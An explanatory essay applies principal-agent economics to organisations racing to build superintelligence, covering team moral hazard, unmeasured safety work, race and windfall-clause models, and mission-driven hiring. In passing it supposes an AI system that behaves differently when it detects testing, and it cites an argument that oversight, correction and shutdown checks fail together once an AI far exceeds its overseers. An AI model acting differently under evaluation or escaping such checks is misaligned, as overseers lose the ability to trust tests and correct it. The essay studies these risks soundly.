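# Principal-agent and incentive problems inside a group building superintelligence, and the institutions meant to contain them

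## What a principal-agent problem is and how it arises in a team

A principal-agent problem arises when one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and the two do not want quite the same thing. Employees are agents of their managers, lawyers of their clients, doctors of their patients, and chief executives of their boards. Economists began to study the problem systematically around 1970, largely to explain why the managers of big companies do not always do what shareholders want.

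A project to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, contains a long chain of principal-agent relationships. Engineers act for executives, and executives act for a board. The board answers to shareholders or to a charitable purpose, and the whole group makes decisions that affect a public that did not hire it. In each relationship, someone relies on work they cannot fully see. People who worry about this have proposed three broad answers: choose people who deserve trust, bind the group through legal rights of control, or make sure that no small group holds such power unchecked. All three draw on ideas that economists developed for much more ordinary cases.

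When a homeowner hires a builder to renovate a kitchen, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder knows whether the wiring behind the plaster is sound, and the homeowner does not. This is an information asymmetry, in which the agent knows things about the work, or about his own motives, that the principal cannot observe. The builder could save a day by doing the wiring badly, and if the fault shows up in five years, he will not pay for the repair. Economists call this temptation moral hazard, and they use the term both when nobody can see the act and when other people bear its consequences. The builder might also find rot under the floor, which the contract does not mention. An agreement that cannot specify what to do in every future situation is an incomplete contract, and somebody must have the right to decide what happens in the situations it leaves out.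 The agency cost is what the homeowner loses because the builder's aims differ from his own, including the fee of the surveyor who checks the wiring.

### Agency costs

Much of the later literature starts from Jensen and Meckling's (1976) account of these losses in *Theory of the Firm*. By their definition, an agency relationship exists whenever a principal hires an agent to do a job for him and leaves some of the decisions to the agent. If both pursue their own ends, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal would not have wanted. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which Jensen and Meckling defined broadly to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The agent can spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that he will not do certain harmful things, or that the principal will be compensated if he does. For example, a builder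 might leave a deposit that he forfeits if the inspection fails. Some divergence usually remains despite monitoring and bonding, and its cost to the principal is the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

So a sensible principal does not try to eliminate the residual loss. A surveyor who costs more than the faults he would find is not worth hiring, and Jensen and Meckling argued for similar reasons that a manager can fall short of the greatest possible value without any inefficiency. This is reassuring only if the principal can absorb the residual loss.

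Jensen and Meckling's main case was the owner-manager who sells shares to outsiders. While he owns the whole company, he bears the full cost of every dollar he wastes. Once he has sold nine tenths of it, he bears only ten cents of that dollar, and the company is worth less in total than if he were still the sole owner. They argued that agency costs also arise at every level of a firm, in universities, unions and government bureaus, and in any cooperative effort, even two people writing a paper together. They also objected to treating an organisation as a person with intentions. In their view, a firm is a legal fiction that ties together contracts among individuals with conflicting aims, and it behaves much like a market. Whether a laboratory "wants" safety therefore depends on what particular people inside it want and on what each of them gains or loses.

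### Why a team that shares its output does too little

The two co-authors have no boss, yet each would be happier if the other did more of the writing. Bengt Holmström turned this into a theorem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). The version here follows Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), which fill in the proof. Two or more people each choose how much effort to make. Effort has a cost to the person who makes it, and nobody can see anyone else's effort, but everyone sees the joint output. A sharing rule sets what each member gets at every possible level of output, and the shares must add up to exactly that output, a condition known as budget balance. Effort is efficient when output minus everyone's costs is as large as possible. The theorem is that no such rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only his own effort.

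Suppose ten people work together, their output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs the person making it e²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. One more unit of effort adds 1 to output at a marginal cost of e, so the team's surplus, which is output minus total cost, is highest when everyone works up to e = 1. Output is then 10, the total cost is 5 and the surplus is 5. Now suppose they split the output equally. Each member receives a tenth of any output he adds but bears the whole cost of his effort, so he stops at e = 0.1. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.95, less than a fifth of what it could have been. Any member who worked harder alone would lose by it, even though all ten would gain if they all did.

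Border proves that no rule for dividing up exactly what the team makes, whether equal shares or something cleverer, can sustain the efficient level of effort. Suppose some rule did hold all ten members at e = 1, and one of them eases off just enough to lower output by 0.01. He saves effort worth very nearly 0.01, so his pay must drop by about that much or he will do it. But nobody can tell who eased off, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by about 0.01, or about 0.1 in total. It can't do that while paying out everything the team makes, because output has fallen by only 0.01. The argument also holds for rules with sudden bonuses and fines. The shorter textbook derivation works only for smooth rules, which is why Border labels it a fake proof.

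The result depends on people caring only about their own pay and effort. If each of the ten instead gave the others' payoffs half the weight of his own, an extra unit of output would be worth 0.1 to him directly plus half of the 0.9 that goes to his colleagues, or 0.55 in all. He would work until his marginal cost of effort reached 0.55.

| | Effort per person | Output | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
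| Efficient | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Equal shares, selfish members | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Equal shares, half weight on others | 0.55 | 5.5 | 1.51 | 3.99 |

The contract is unchanged, but the team recovers about four fifths of the possible surplus. In a team of n people who put weight a on one another's payoffs, each person's effort is (1 + a(n − 1))/n. In a team of a thousand selfish people, each would exert effort of only 0.001. With a weight of one half, effort never drops below 0.5 at any team size, and at least three quarters of the surplus survives. Altruism can therefore substitute for incentives, and it matters most in large groups, where shared rewards are a weak motive.

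The ten people in the example care about each other, but the calculation leaves out everyone outside the team. Devoted colleagues could therefore work as hard as they can on something that harms everyone else. People may also care about their colleagues' pay for reasons other than altruism. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of this literature, covers workers who enjoy being ahead and workers who dislike inequality. In the survey's model, collective rewards suit people who dislike inequality strongly enough, and rewards for beating a colleague suit status-seekers. A research group presumably contains some of both.

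The theorem has exceptions, and a couple of them matter for work on dangerous technology. One is jobs in which every contribution is indispensable. If output in the example is instead ten times the smallest effort anyone makes, then under equal shares a member who slackens a little from e = 1 loses as much pay as he saves in effort, and e = 1 becomes an equilibrium. Some safety work may be like this, such as a containment procedure that fails if any one of ten people is careless. But every other common level of effort between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium too, because someone who suspects that a colleague has been careless has no reason to take care himself.

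Colleagues can often see what a principal cannot, so the principal can ask them to report on each other. Fleckinger and colleagues describe a scheme in which each worker reports on his teammate before the results come in. He earns a bonus for reporting that the teammate slacked, but pays a larger fine if the teammate then succeeds. Designed properly, the scheme gets everyone to work and report truthfully. It can fail if colleagues prefer to protect one another, as people who expect to deal with each other for years have reason to do. But members of a lasting partnership can also hold each other to an unwritten understanding, even when they share out everything they make.

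In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the team's joint output. They judged American survey data on employment to be consistent with this finding.

### An outsider who takes the output

Holmström's remedy was to drop budget balance. Somebody outside the team promises each member a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level, and keeps all the output if it does not. In the ten-person example, the outsider might promise each member 0.9 for an output of 10. If the others work, a member who also works gets 0.9 and spends 0.5 on effort, while one who slackens at all makes the team miss the target and gets nothing. Each member therefore does better by working, and the outsider never has to find out who did what. The outsider threatens to take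 more than the shortfall, which the team could not credibly do to itself. Fleckinger and colleagues note that this gave economists a new reason for firms to have outside owners. In an earlier theory, the owner's role was to monitor individual workers, which a distant shareholder with little knowledge of operations cannot do.

Even with this remedy, idleness is still an equilibrium, because anyone who expects the others to be idle would have to produce the whole 10 himself at a cost of 50. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the scheme does not generally secure efficient effort when members dislike risk. Rasmusen also studied what he called a "massacre" contract, which keeps the money inside the team and punishes all but one member when output is low. It reaches the efficient result in more circumstances than any other budget-balanced contract, but a research staff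 seems unlikely to sign one.

鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of Eswaran and Kotwal's 1984 paper *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, sets out the objection that the outsider who stands to collect the forfeited output brings a moral hazard of his own, so efficiency is no longer certain. In the ten-person example, the outsider keeps 1 when the team meets its target. If he secretly pays one member 0.5 to stay at home, that member is better off than he would be working, output falls to 9, and the outsider keeps 8.5 after the payment.

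An outsider who holds a group building superintelligence to a target must be able to tell whether the group has met it, and to take the output away if it has not. The outsider should also have no wish to see the group fail. Shareholders can check revenue and will punish a shortfall, but the target that matters to everyone else is safety, and whether a system is safe may become clear only after its release, or too late for any penalty to matter. A government might have the power to confiscate the system, but it would then own a superintelligence whenever it declared the project a failure. Like the bribing outsider, it would gain from the group's failure, but on a far larger scale. The public has the best claim to be the injured party, but it has no contract with anyone. A trust or charity with no use for the output comes closest to meeting these conditions, but its effectiveness would depend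 on its control rights, which are its legal powers to decide what the contracts leave open.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Most jobs involve several tasks rather than the single kind of effort described so far, so pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. For example, the homeowner might offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why such bonuses are rare in home renovation when delays are so common and unpleasant. They answered that the homeowner can measure the completion date but not attention to detail, so the bonus would encourage the builder to finish on time at the expense of careful work.

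In their model, the builder cares about his pay and his total effort, but not about which tasks the effort goes to. Any bonus for speed, however small, therefore leads him to put all his effort into speed and none into care, which nobody can measure. If the kitchen is worthless without some care, a fixed fee works better than any bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. Under a fixed fee he has no preference about how to divide his time, so he does what the homeowner asks. They state openly that this result assumes people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive. The builder must therefore be a little like what later writers call a motivated agent, a worker who values the mission for its own sake and not only for pay.

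*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), compares this with the older theory of a single task. In that theory, the best commission rate on output is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure and c″ is how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. If the measure is perfectly precise, the best rate is 1, the strongest useful incentive. But if a second task that can't be measured competes for the same hours, the best rate on the perfectly measured task can fall to zero.

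Suppose a researcher divides his week between making an AI system more capable and checking whether it is safe. His capability work produces benchmark scores that anyone can read. A safety check that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or he may not have looked very hard. If bonuses and promotions depend on the scores, he will gradually spend more of his time on capability, even if nobody in charge intended it. Owning shares in the company can have the same effect if the share price responds to capability but not to the quality of the safety checks.

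How bad this gets depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also allows for tasks that help one another, in which case rewarding the measured task increases the other too. For example, someone who has spent months improving a system may find its flaws faster than a newcomer. That benefit probably shrinks under a deadline, because each extra check takes time away from the release. The theory does not determine which effect is larger in a given laboratory.

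People may also manipulate a measure. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured its branch managers' sales daily and kept tightening the goals. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties. Thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned, and the chief executive eventually left too. In Atlanta, where teachers faced pressure over test results, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. Holmström also mentions the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's exploration arm had pushed hard for measurable results at the expense of safety, which he calls only one likely cause among many.

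Scandals like these are weak evidence on their own, because nobody writes about firms where strong incentives did no harm. The ordinary patterns that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite are more persuasive. Among makers of electronic components, the perceived difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force, whose pay it can keep flat, or used independent agents. Fast-food chains let a franchisee keep at least 90 percent of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned store typically gets no explicit incentive.

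One remedy is to keep pay flat. Another is to divide the jobs, giving one person the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another person the unmeasurable ones on a fixed salary. A laboratory that sets up a separate safety team is doing roughly this. It helps to the extent that the work can be separated, but a safety team often depends on choices that the builders made months before. Whoever oversees both teams still has to weigh a visible result against an uncertain warning, and so faces the same two-task problem.

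### Several principals

An executive in such a project has several principals. Investors want returns, a government may want an advantage over its rivals, and the public's interests include survival. An agent with several principals has more freedom than he would under any one of them. He can tell the investors that regulators forced a delay, and tell the regulators that the investors would not tolerate one. Each principal sees only part of what he does and what he has promised the others. Each also has reason to lobby him for its own ends at the others' expense.

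The principals also have a team problem among themselves, because monitoring an agent takes work and the benefits go to all of them. If a company has a thousand equal shareholders, one who examines the accounts does all the work and gets a thousandth of the gain, so he is likely to leave the work to someone else, as the ten selfish workers did. A member of the public has a proportionally smaller stake and far less information. Overseers also sometimes do the opposite and waste effort by separately inspecting the same thing.

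When there are many principals, they usually appoint one representative, such as a board or an elected body, to deal with the agent. This reduces the problem to one with a single principal, provided that the representative wants roughly what they want. The representative is also an agent, so the principals have to watch it too.

Having several principals also makes the problem of unmeasured work worse. Investors can see revenue and benchmark scores and can pay for them. The public cares most about the part of the work that is hardest to measure, but it doesn't pay the staff. Even if every investor would privately like a careful project, the staff will mostly be rewarded for measurable results.

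## Why building superintelligence makes the problem harder

### The chain of delegation

A chief executive who answers to several principals is also one link in the chain that runs from the staff through the leaders, the board and the funders to the public. At every link, the agent knows things the principal does not and may gain by withholding them.

A researcher who tests a system knows how hard he looked for faults and whether he dropped a test that kept giving unfavorable results, but his manager sees a report that the tests went well. The researcher may gain a promotion, shares that rise in value at launch, and lasting credit for the work.

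The chief executive may gain wealth, fame and command of the most powerful technology anyone has built from building superintelligence. He knows which warnings reached him and how dangerous he privately thinks the system is. The board learns most of this from him, along with most of what it knows about rivals. If he exaggerates a rival's progress to justify hurrying, the directors have little to check his account against.

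Directors and funders may gain enormous returns, and they know which risks they accepted and what they would have lost by delaying, while the public sees products and press releases. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, stress that AI firms also have internal systems more capable than the ones they have released, so even a careful outsider may be judging the danger of systems the firms have already surpassed.

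The link to the public is the weakest, because the public never appointed the group. Democracies also give power to unelected bodies, such as central banks and courts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this works because the principal can monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost is writing about a superintelligent AI system that governs people, but the same conditions apply to a laboratory. The public can do these things only through a government, whose officials are agents with their own aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

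Bad news also gets lost on the way up. Suppose a researcher finds an alarming fault, and the researcher, the chief executive and the board each have an 80 percent chance of passing on what they know. The public then learns of the fault about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), even though nobody in the chain is especially dishonest.

### Rushing or delaying

Suppose a project's leader can launch his system soon or spend longer on safety. If he rushes, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and his chance of being first is 80 percent. Delaying lowers these chances to 5 percent and 50 percent, respectively. He values a good outcome at 100 if he is first and at 20 if a rival is, and catastrophe at 0.

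- Rushing is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 75.6 to him.
- Delay is worth 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57 to him.

The public values any good outcome at 100, whoever wins, so his rushing is worth 90 to the public and his delaying is worth 95. He still rushes, and he prefers it by a wide margin. Even a delay that removed all the danger would be worth only 60 to him. If delay still left a 5 percent risk, he would prefer rushing until the risk from rushing reached about 32 percent. He doesn't have to be unusually selfish to choose this way, since he would rush even if he valued a rival's success at 80.

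This kind of reasoning goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which gives a team a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. The leader in the example has an enmity of 0.8.

The example assumes that the risk is the same whoever wins, as if a delay gave everyone time to make their systems safer. Armstrong and colleagues assumed instead that the risk depends on the winner's own precautions. If so, a delay by the leader makes only the leader's system safer, and it gives a possibly reckless rival a better chance of winning. The table shows how much this difference in assumptions matters.

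| | Leader: rush | Leader: delay | Public: rush | Public: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk whoever wins | 75.6 | 57 | 90 | 95 |
| Rival's system always has a 30% risk | 74.8 | 54.5 | 86 | 82.5 |
| Rival's system is perfectly safe | 76 | 57.5 | 92 | 97.5 |

Once the risk from the rival's system is above about 18 percent, the public is better off if the leader rushes. A leader who claims that the world is safer if he builds superintelligence first may therefore be right. But he would want to rush even if the rival's system were perfectly safe, so the public can't learn anything about the rival from his claim.

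### Power, and punishment that comes too late

The leader rushes because he values a rival's success so little. This would be odd if the prize were only money, since a technology that made the world much richer would probably enrich the runner-up too. But two rivals cannot both be in charge. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes teams that compete for wealth or power and take risks that society would consider irresponsible, even when they understand the dangers. A board could try to pay the leader to wait, but it would have to make up the 18.6 points he loses by delaying, and a salary is a poor substitute if he wants to decide how the world uses superintelligence.

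Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much of the hurry comes from the prize. In Gan's model, several laboratories choose how fast to develop AI, and another month of delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. A laboratory accepts the extra month only if the reduction is large enough. For N laboratories, the reduction it demands is

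Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that. A common rule that bound all three would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

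In the model, competing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and chose κ to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed. That choice largely guarantees that the contest looks important. The model provides better evidence that impatience and shared risk alone would not produce such a fast race.

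If developers rush because of the prize, sharing it should help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by every developer to donate a fraction τ of any enormous profits to good causes. If d is how bad a developer finds the donation relative to a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Suppose the leader in the example has d = 0.2. If everyone pledged half, his enmity would fall from 0.8 to about 0.44, and he would still rush. He would choose delay only once the pledge reached about 82 percent. The calculation also assumes the winner can divide the prize and give it away, which is easier with profits than with power.

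The winner might not keep the pledge either. Bova and colleagues note the worry that a firm with such a windfall could gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings. Most remedies for moral hazard rely on a penalty after the event, such as a builder losing his deposit or a bank paying a fine. Courts can enforce these penalties because they are stronger than the builder or the bank. Someone who controls a superintelligence may have no reason to fear a court, or to care whether his principals will ever deal with him again. To influence him, a penalty has to take effect before he wins.

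Other safeguards may weaken at the same time. Rost describes three checks on a governing body: accountability, the ability to correct it or shut it down, and the ability to contest its decisions. These work independently while the body is only somewhat more capable than the people it governs. Rost argues that they begin to fail together once it is far more capable, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it. A few people with sole use of a superintelligence would have much the same advantage over everyone else.

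### Who bears the harm

A company's shareholders can lose their investment, and its staff can lose their jobs and their lives, but far more people outside the company can lose their lives too. If a project has 3,000 staff and investors and a catastrophe kills all eight billion people, fewer than one in two million of the dead will be from the project. Someone who cared only about himself and his colleagues would ignore almost all of the harm.

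The same thing happens between competing laboratories. In Gan's model, each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the rest falls on its rivals. This makes every reason to hurry, including the wish to win, three times as strong relative to the danger. If each laboratory counted all the danger it added, it would accept another month's delay for a 2.75 percent reduction in danger instead of 8.3 percent. Even that calculation includes only what the laboratories themselves could lose. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and they note that firms would find restraint easier if they cared about any of the wider losses.

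### What nobody can check or write down

A researcher who splits his week between capability and safety work has little to show his principals when a careful check finds nothing. They may also learn little about how careful he or the leader has been from a launch that goes well. Suppose a board thinks its leader is equally likely to be careful, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, or careless, with a 10 percent risk. After a launch without a catastrophe, it should raise its probability that he is careful only from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or just over 51 percent. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but the board might not survive to act on it.

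Inspecting the work is better than waiting for results, but it doesn't remove the reason to hurry. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept to their old speed. But they would respond by going faster, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. An auditor who looked only at the safety work would therefore overestimate the improvement.

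A board could instead write a contract that says what the leader must do. Suppose it forbids a launch until the system passes an agreed set of tests. The system passes, but two researchers suspect that it behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. The contract doesn't cover this. In an ordinary industry, the parties could renegotiate, or a court could look at what similar firms usually do. Here there is no usual practice for a court to look at, and a rival may launch next month, which leaves little time to renegotiate. The decision falls to whoever is in charge that day, probably the person with the most to gain from going ahead.

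### Does shared danger align everyone?

If a catastrophe would kill the project's leader, directors and staff along with everyone else, they may already seem to have all the incentive they need to prevent it.

Catastrophe would be as bad for the leader in the example as for the public. He rushes because he and the public value the good outcomes differently. The same is true in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where disaster is equally bad for every team. When no team knows how capable any of them is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams, n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent with two teams and 75 percent with five. If enmity falls to 0.2, even five teams take full precautions.

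Shared danger discourages racing more when it is large. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that can speed up or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and when the danger is high enough, only restraint is. This result is the strongest support for the objection. But the firms in the model agree about how large the danger is, while the people in a real project may not. Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

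People who agree that the danger is high can still fail to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) begins with a public discussion in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, a firm facing high risk wants to stop only if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If they take long enough to find out, both may continue until disaster, and they certainly will if each has too little trust that the other is rational.

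Similarly, the leader in the rush-or-delay example would be glad to sign an agreement to delay but would then be tempted to break it. If he and his rival both delayed and his chance of being first stayed at 80 percent, he would get 79.8, which is more than he gets from rushing. If he could then secretly rush and raise that chance to 90 percent, he would get 82.8.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in the racer's own interest. They think that people overestimate the gains from racing, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If the leader's rival sped up in response, so that rushing gave him less than about a 54 percent chance of being first, delay would be better for him even with his present values. His decision therefore depends heavily on how much of a lead he can gain by taking extra risk, and a leader who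 is behind in the race may not judge that calmly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. No lives depended on the game, so it is weak evidence of how people behave when they fear for their lives.

Fear of death can be a reason to hurry. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. When he counts only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A leader who reasons this way may sincerely believe he is serving the public. But someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from a catastrophe, so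 the public is not a single principal with one view of the risk.

### How large agency losses usually are

These problems may be less severe than they sound, because people delegate important work every day and mostly come out ahead. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replying to the fear that more capable AI agents would leave people worse off. He argued that agency losses are usually modest and grow roughly in line with the activity. If we do twice as much, we lose about twice as much to our agents, and we are still better off. He also had not seen any finding that smarter agents cause more trouble. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are typically limited. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably do better with cleverer advisers.

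Carlier and Davidson examined the same literature, also with AI systems in mind, and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they cannot show how often an agent does something harmful that the principal never thought of. Most also assume that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions can also alter the results a good deal, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another.

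Hanson's argument is in one way stronger for people than for AI systems, because economists developed principal-agent models to explain people. But human agents may want leisure, perks or a larger organization to run, and AI systems may lack such motives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. Carlier and Davidson's doubt about principals who are less rational than their agents matters less here, since directors are not usually much less intelligent than chief executives. Their points about unforeseen actions and enforcement apply fully to people. They expect competition among agents to limit losses when anyone can copy an AI system, but competition helps less when only a few people can do the work.

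Hanson also listed conditions that make agency problems worse, and a superintelligence project meets several of them. Much of what the agents know and do is hidden, the results are noisy, and the agents are hard to replace and can easily coordinate.

Even a modest loss may be too much when a group is building superintelligence. In the rush-or-delay example, the public gets 90 instead of 95, a loss of about 5 percent, which would be unremarkable in most businesses. But if catastrophe means that everyone dies, those 5 points are an extra one-in-twenty chance of losing eight billion people, or 400 million deaths on average.

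## The view that trustworthy people are the main safeguard

A project can choose people who would do the right thing unsupervised, even if nobody can measure careful work or foresee the most important decisions when writing a contract. A researcher who wants the system to be safe keeps looking for faults after he has run the required tests, even though his manager would never know if he stopped. When something happens that his contract does not cover, he considers what it was meant to achieve. Choosing such people also helps where penalties would come too late, since someone who does not want to seize power does not have to be deterred.

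The leader in the rush-or-delay example would have delayed if he had valued a rival's success at more than about 83, compared with 100 for his own. This is a demanding standard, because few ambitious people would value a rival's success in such a race nearly as much as their own.

### Workers who value the mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out what an employer gains from hiring people who share the organisation's mission. In their model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success equals the worker's effort, e, which the employer cannot see. This effort costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and, apart from pay, θ to the worker. The employer pays a low fixed wage and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds.

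The worker gains b + θ from success, so he chooses effort e = b + θ. Motivation therefore produces as much effort as an equal amount of bonus, but the employer doesn't have to pay for it. The employer sets the bonus to maximise (π − b)(b + θ), where the first term is what he keeps from a success and the second is the chance of success. The best bonus is (π − θ)/2 if the employer values success more than the worker does, and zero otherwise. The table shows three workers when π = 0.6.

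| Worker | Value he puts on success (θ) | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about pay | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Cares about a somewhat different mission | 0.1 | 0.25 | 35% | 0.12 |
| Shares the employer's mission | 0.3 | 0.15 | 45% | 0.20 |

The worker who shares the mission gets half the bonus of the one who cares only about pay, and is 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The worker in the middle row may be just as public-spirited but want something slightly different. Doctors disagree about how to treat patients, and two altruistic AI researchers can disagree about whether to publish a discovery or delay a launch. The employer can narrow the gap by committing to a compromise between his ideal mission and the worker's. If he is free to change the mission after hiring, motivated people will be harder to recruit and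 may become discouraged. Besley and Ghatak see this as a reason to have trustees who guard the mission.

The model assumes that everyone can see whether the project succeeded. If nobody can tell, as with a safety check that finds nothing, no bonus can depend on success, so effort equals θ. The worker who cares only about pay does nothing, while the one who shares the mission still makes an effort of 0.3. The employer can then raise effort only by selecting workers who share the mission. Even that worker's effort is well below the 0.9 that would be best for the two of them together, because he considers what success is worth to him but not what it is worth to his employer.

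The argument depends mainly on the employer knowing which kind of worker he is hiring. Besley and Ghatak assume he can tell perfectly, but in practice altruism is hard to verify and may not last. If he mistakes a worker who cares only about pay for one who shares the mission, he offers a bonus of 0.15, the chance of success falls to 15 percent, and he gains about 0.07 instead of 0.09. That loss is small for an ordinary firm, but a project that relied on the worker's character instead of other safeguards could lose far more.

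A worker who shares the mission may also get better offers elsewhere. Suppose profit-seeking firms compete so hard for staff that they pay a bonus of 0.6, the whole value of a success. After subtracting the cost of his effort, a worker there gains 0.18 on top of his fixed wage, compared with about 0.10 at the organisation whose mission he shares. To keep him, that organisation must double his bonus to 0.3, which is still only half of what the firms pay. It then relies much more on rewards for visible success, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that such rewards draw effort away from work that nobody can measure.

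Hospitals provide some evidence for the model. American studies that Besley and Ghatak cite found that for-profit hospitals use performance bonuses for managers more than nonprofit ones do. As managed care spread and competition increased, nonprofit hospitals began to tie top managers' pay more closely to economic results. But the first finding has another possible explanation. A hospital that cares more about unmeasured quality has reason to avoid bonuses whatever its managers' motives.

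Matching people to a mission can also make an organisation resist change. This could matter a great deal if everyone at a laboratory had joined to build a safe superintelligence and the evidence began to suggest that they should stop.

### A team chosen for altruism

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), planned to rely on choosing the right people. Its 2012 plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, listed what it would require of those building a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that reliably acts in humanity's interests. They had to be hard-working, unusually rational, and about as good at mathematics as medal winners at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also had to be altruistic, because their work might decide humanity's fate, and trustworthy, because less careful people could do harm with the team's designs. Finally,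 they had to be committed enough to turn down offers from hedge funds or Google, since anyone who left would take dangerous knowledge with them.

The institute conceded in its plan that the number of qualified people on Earth might be very close to zero, so it hoped to develop some. It would start with people who had mathematical ability, which it considered the hardest quality to teach, then train them in rationality and the risks of AI. From the few who became committed, it would pick the most altruistic and trustworthy, try them out for three months, and keep the best.

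A reader of the plan estimated that the olympiad produces fewer than 500 medallists a year. If one in ten of them met each of the other five requirements, and the traits were unrelated, someone would meet all the requirements about once every 200 years. Training should raise that rate, and the institute did not insist on actual medals. But with so many requirements, it would almost certainly have to compromise on some.

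Another reader questioned whether the requirements were compatible. The reader argued that a highly rational person would be uncertain about morality and so might not count as altruistic. Such a person would also be ready to give up work on AI risk if the evidence changed. The reader would have preferred the more rational candidate to the more altruistic one. The plan also seemed to call for one philosopher among many mathematicians, and the reader asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes.

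In October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI discussed its strategy with three outsiders. MIRI lists them as Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is mostly technical. No participant asks in it what would keep the members of a Friendly AI team honest, although MIRI edited the text, partly for privacy. Yudkowsky asked how an AI could still go wrong if it worked exactly as its owner wanted and he could see everything inside it. Karnofsky answered that the wrong person might get hold of it. Yudkowsky said "Okay, any other ways?" and the conversation moved on.

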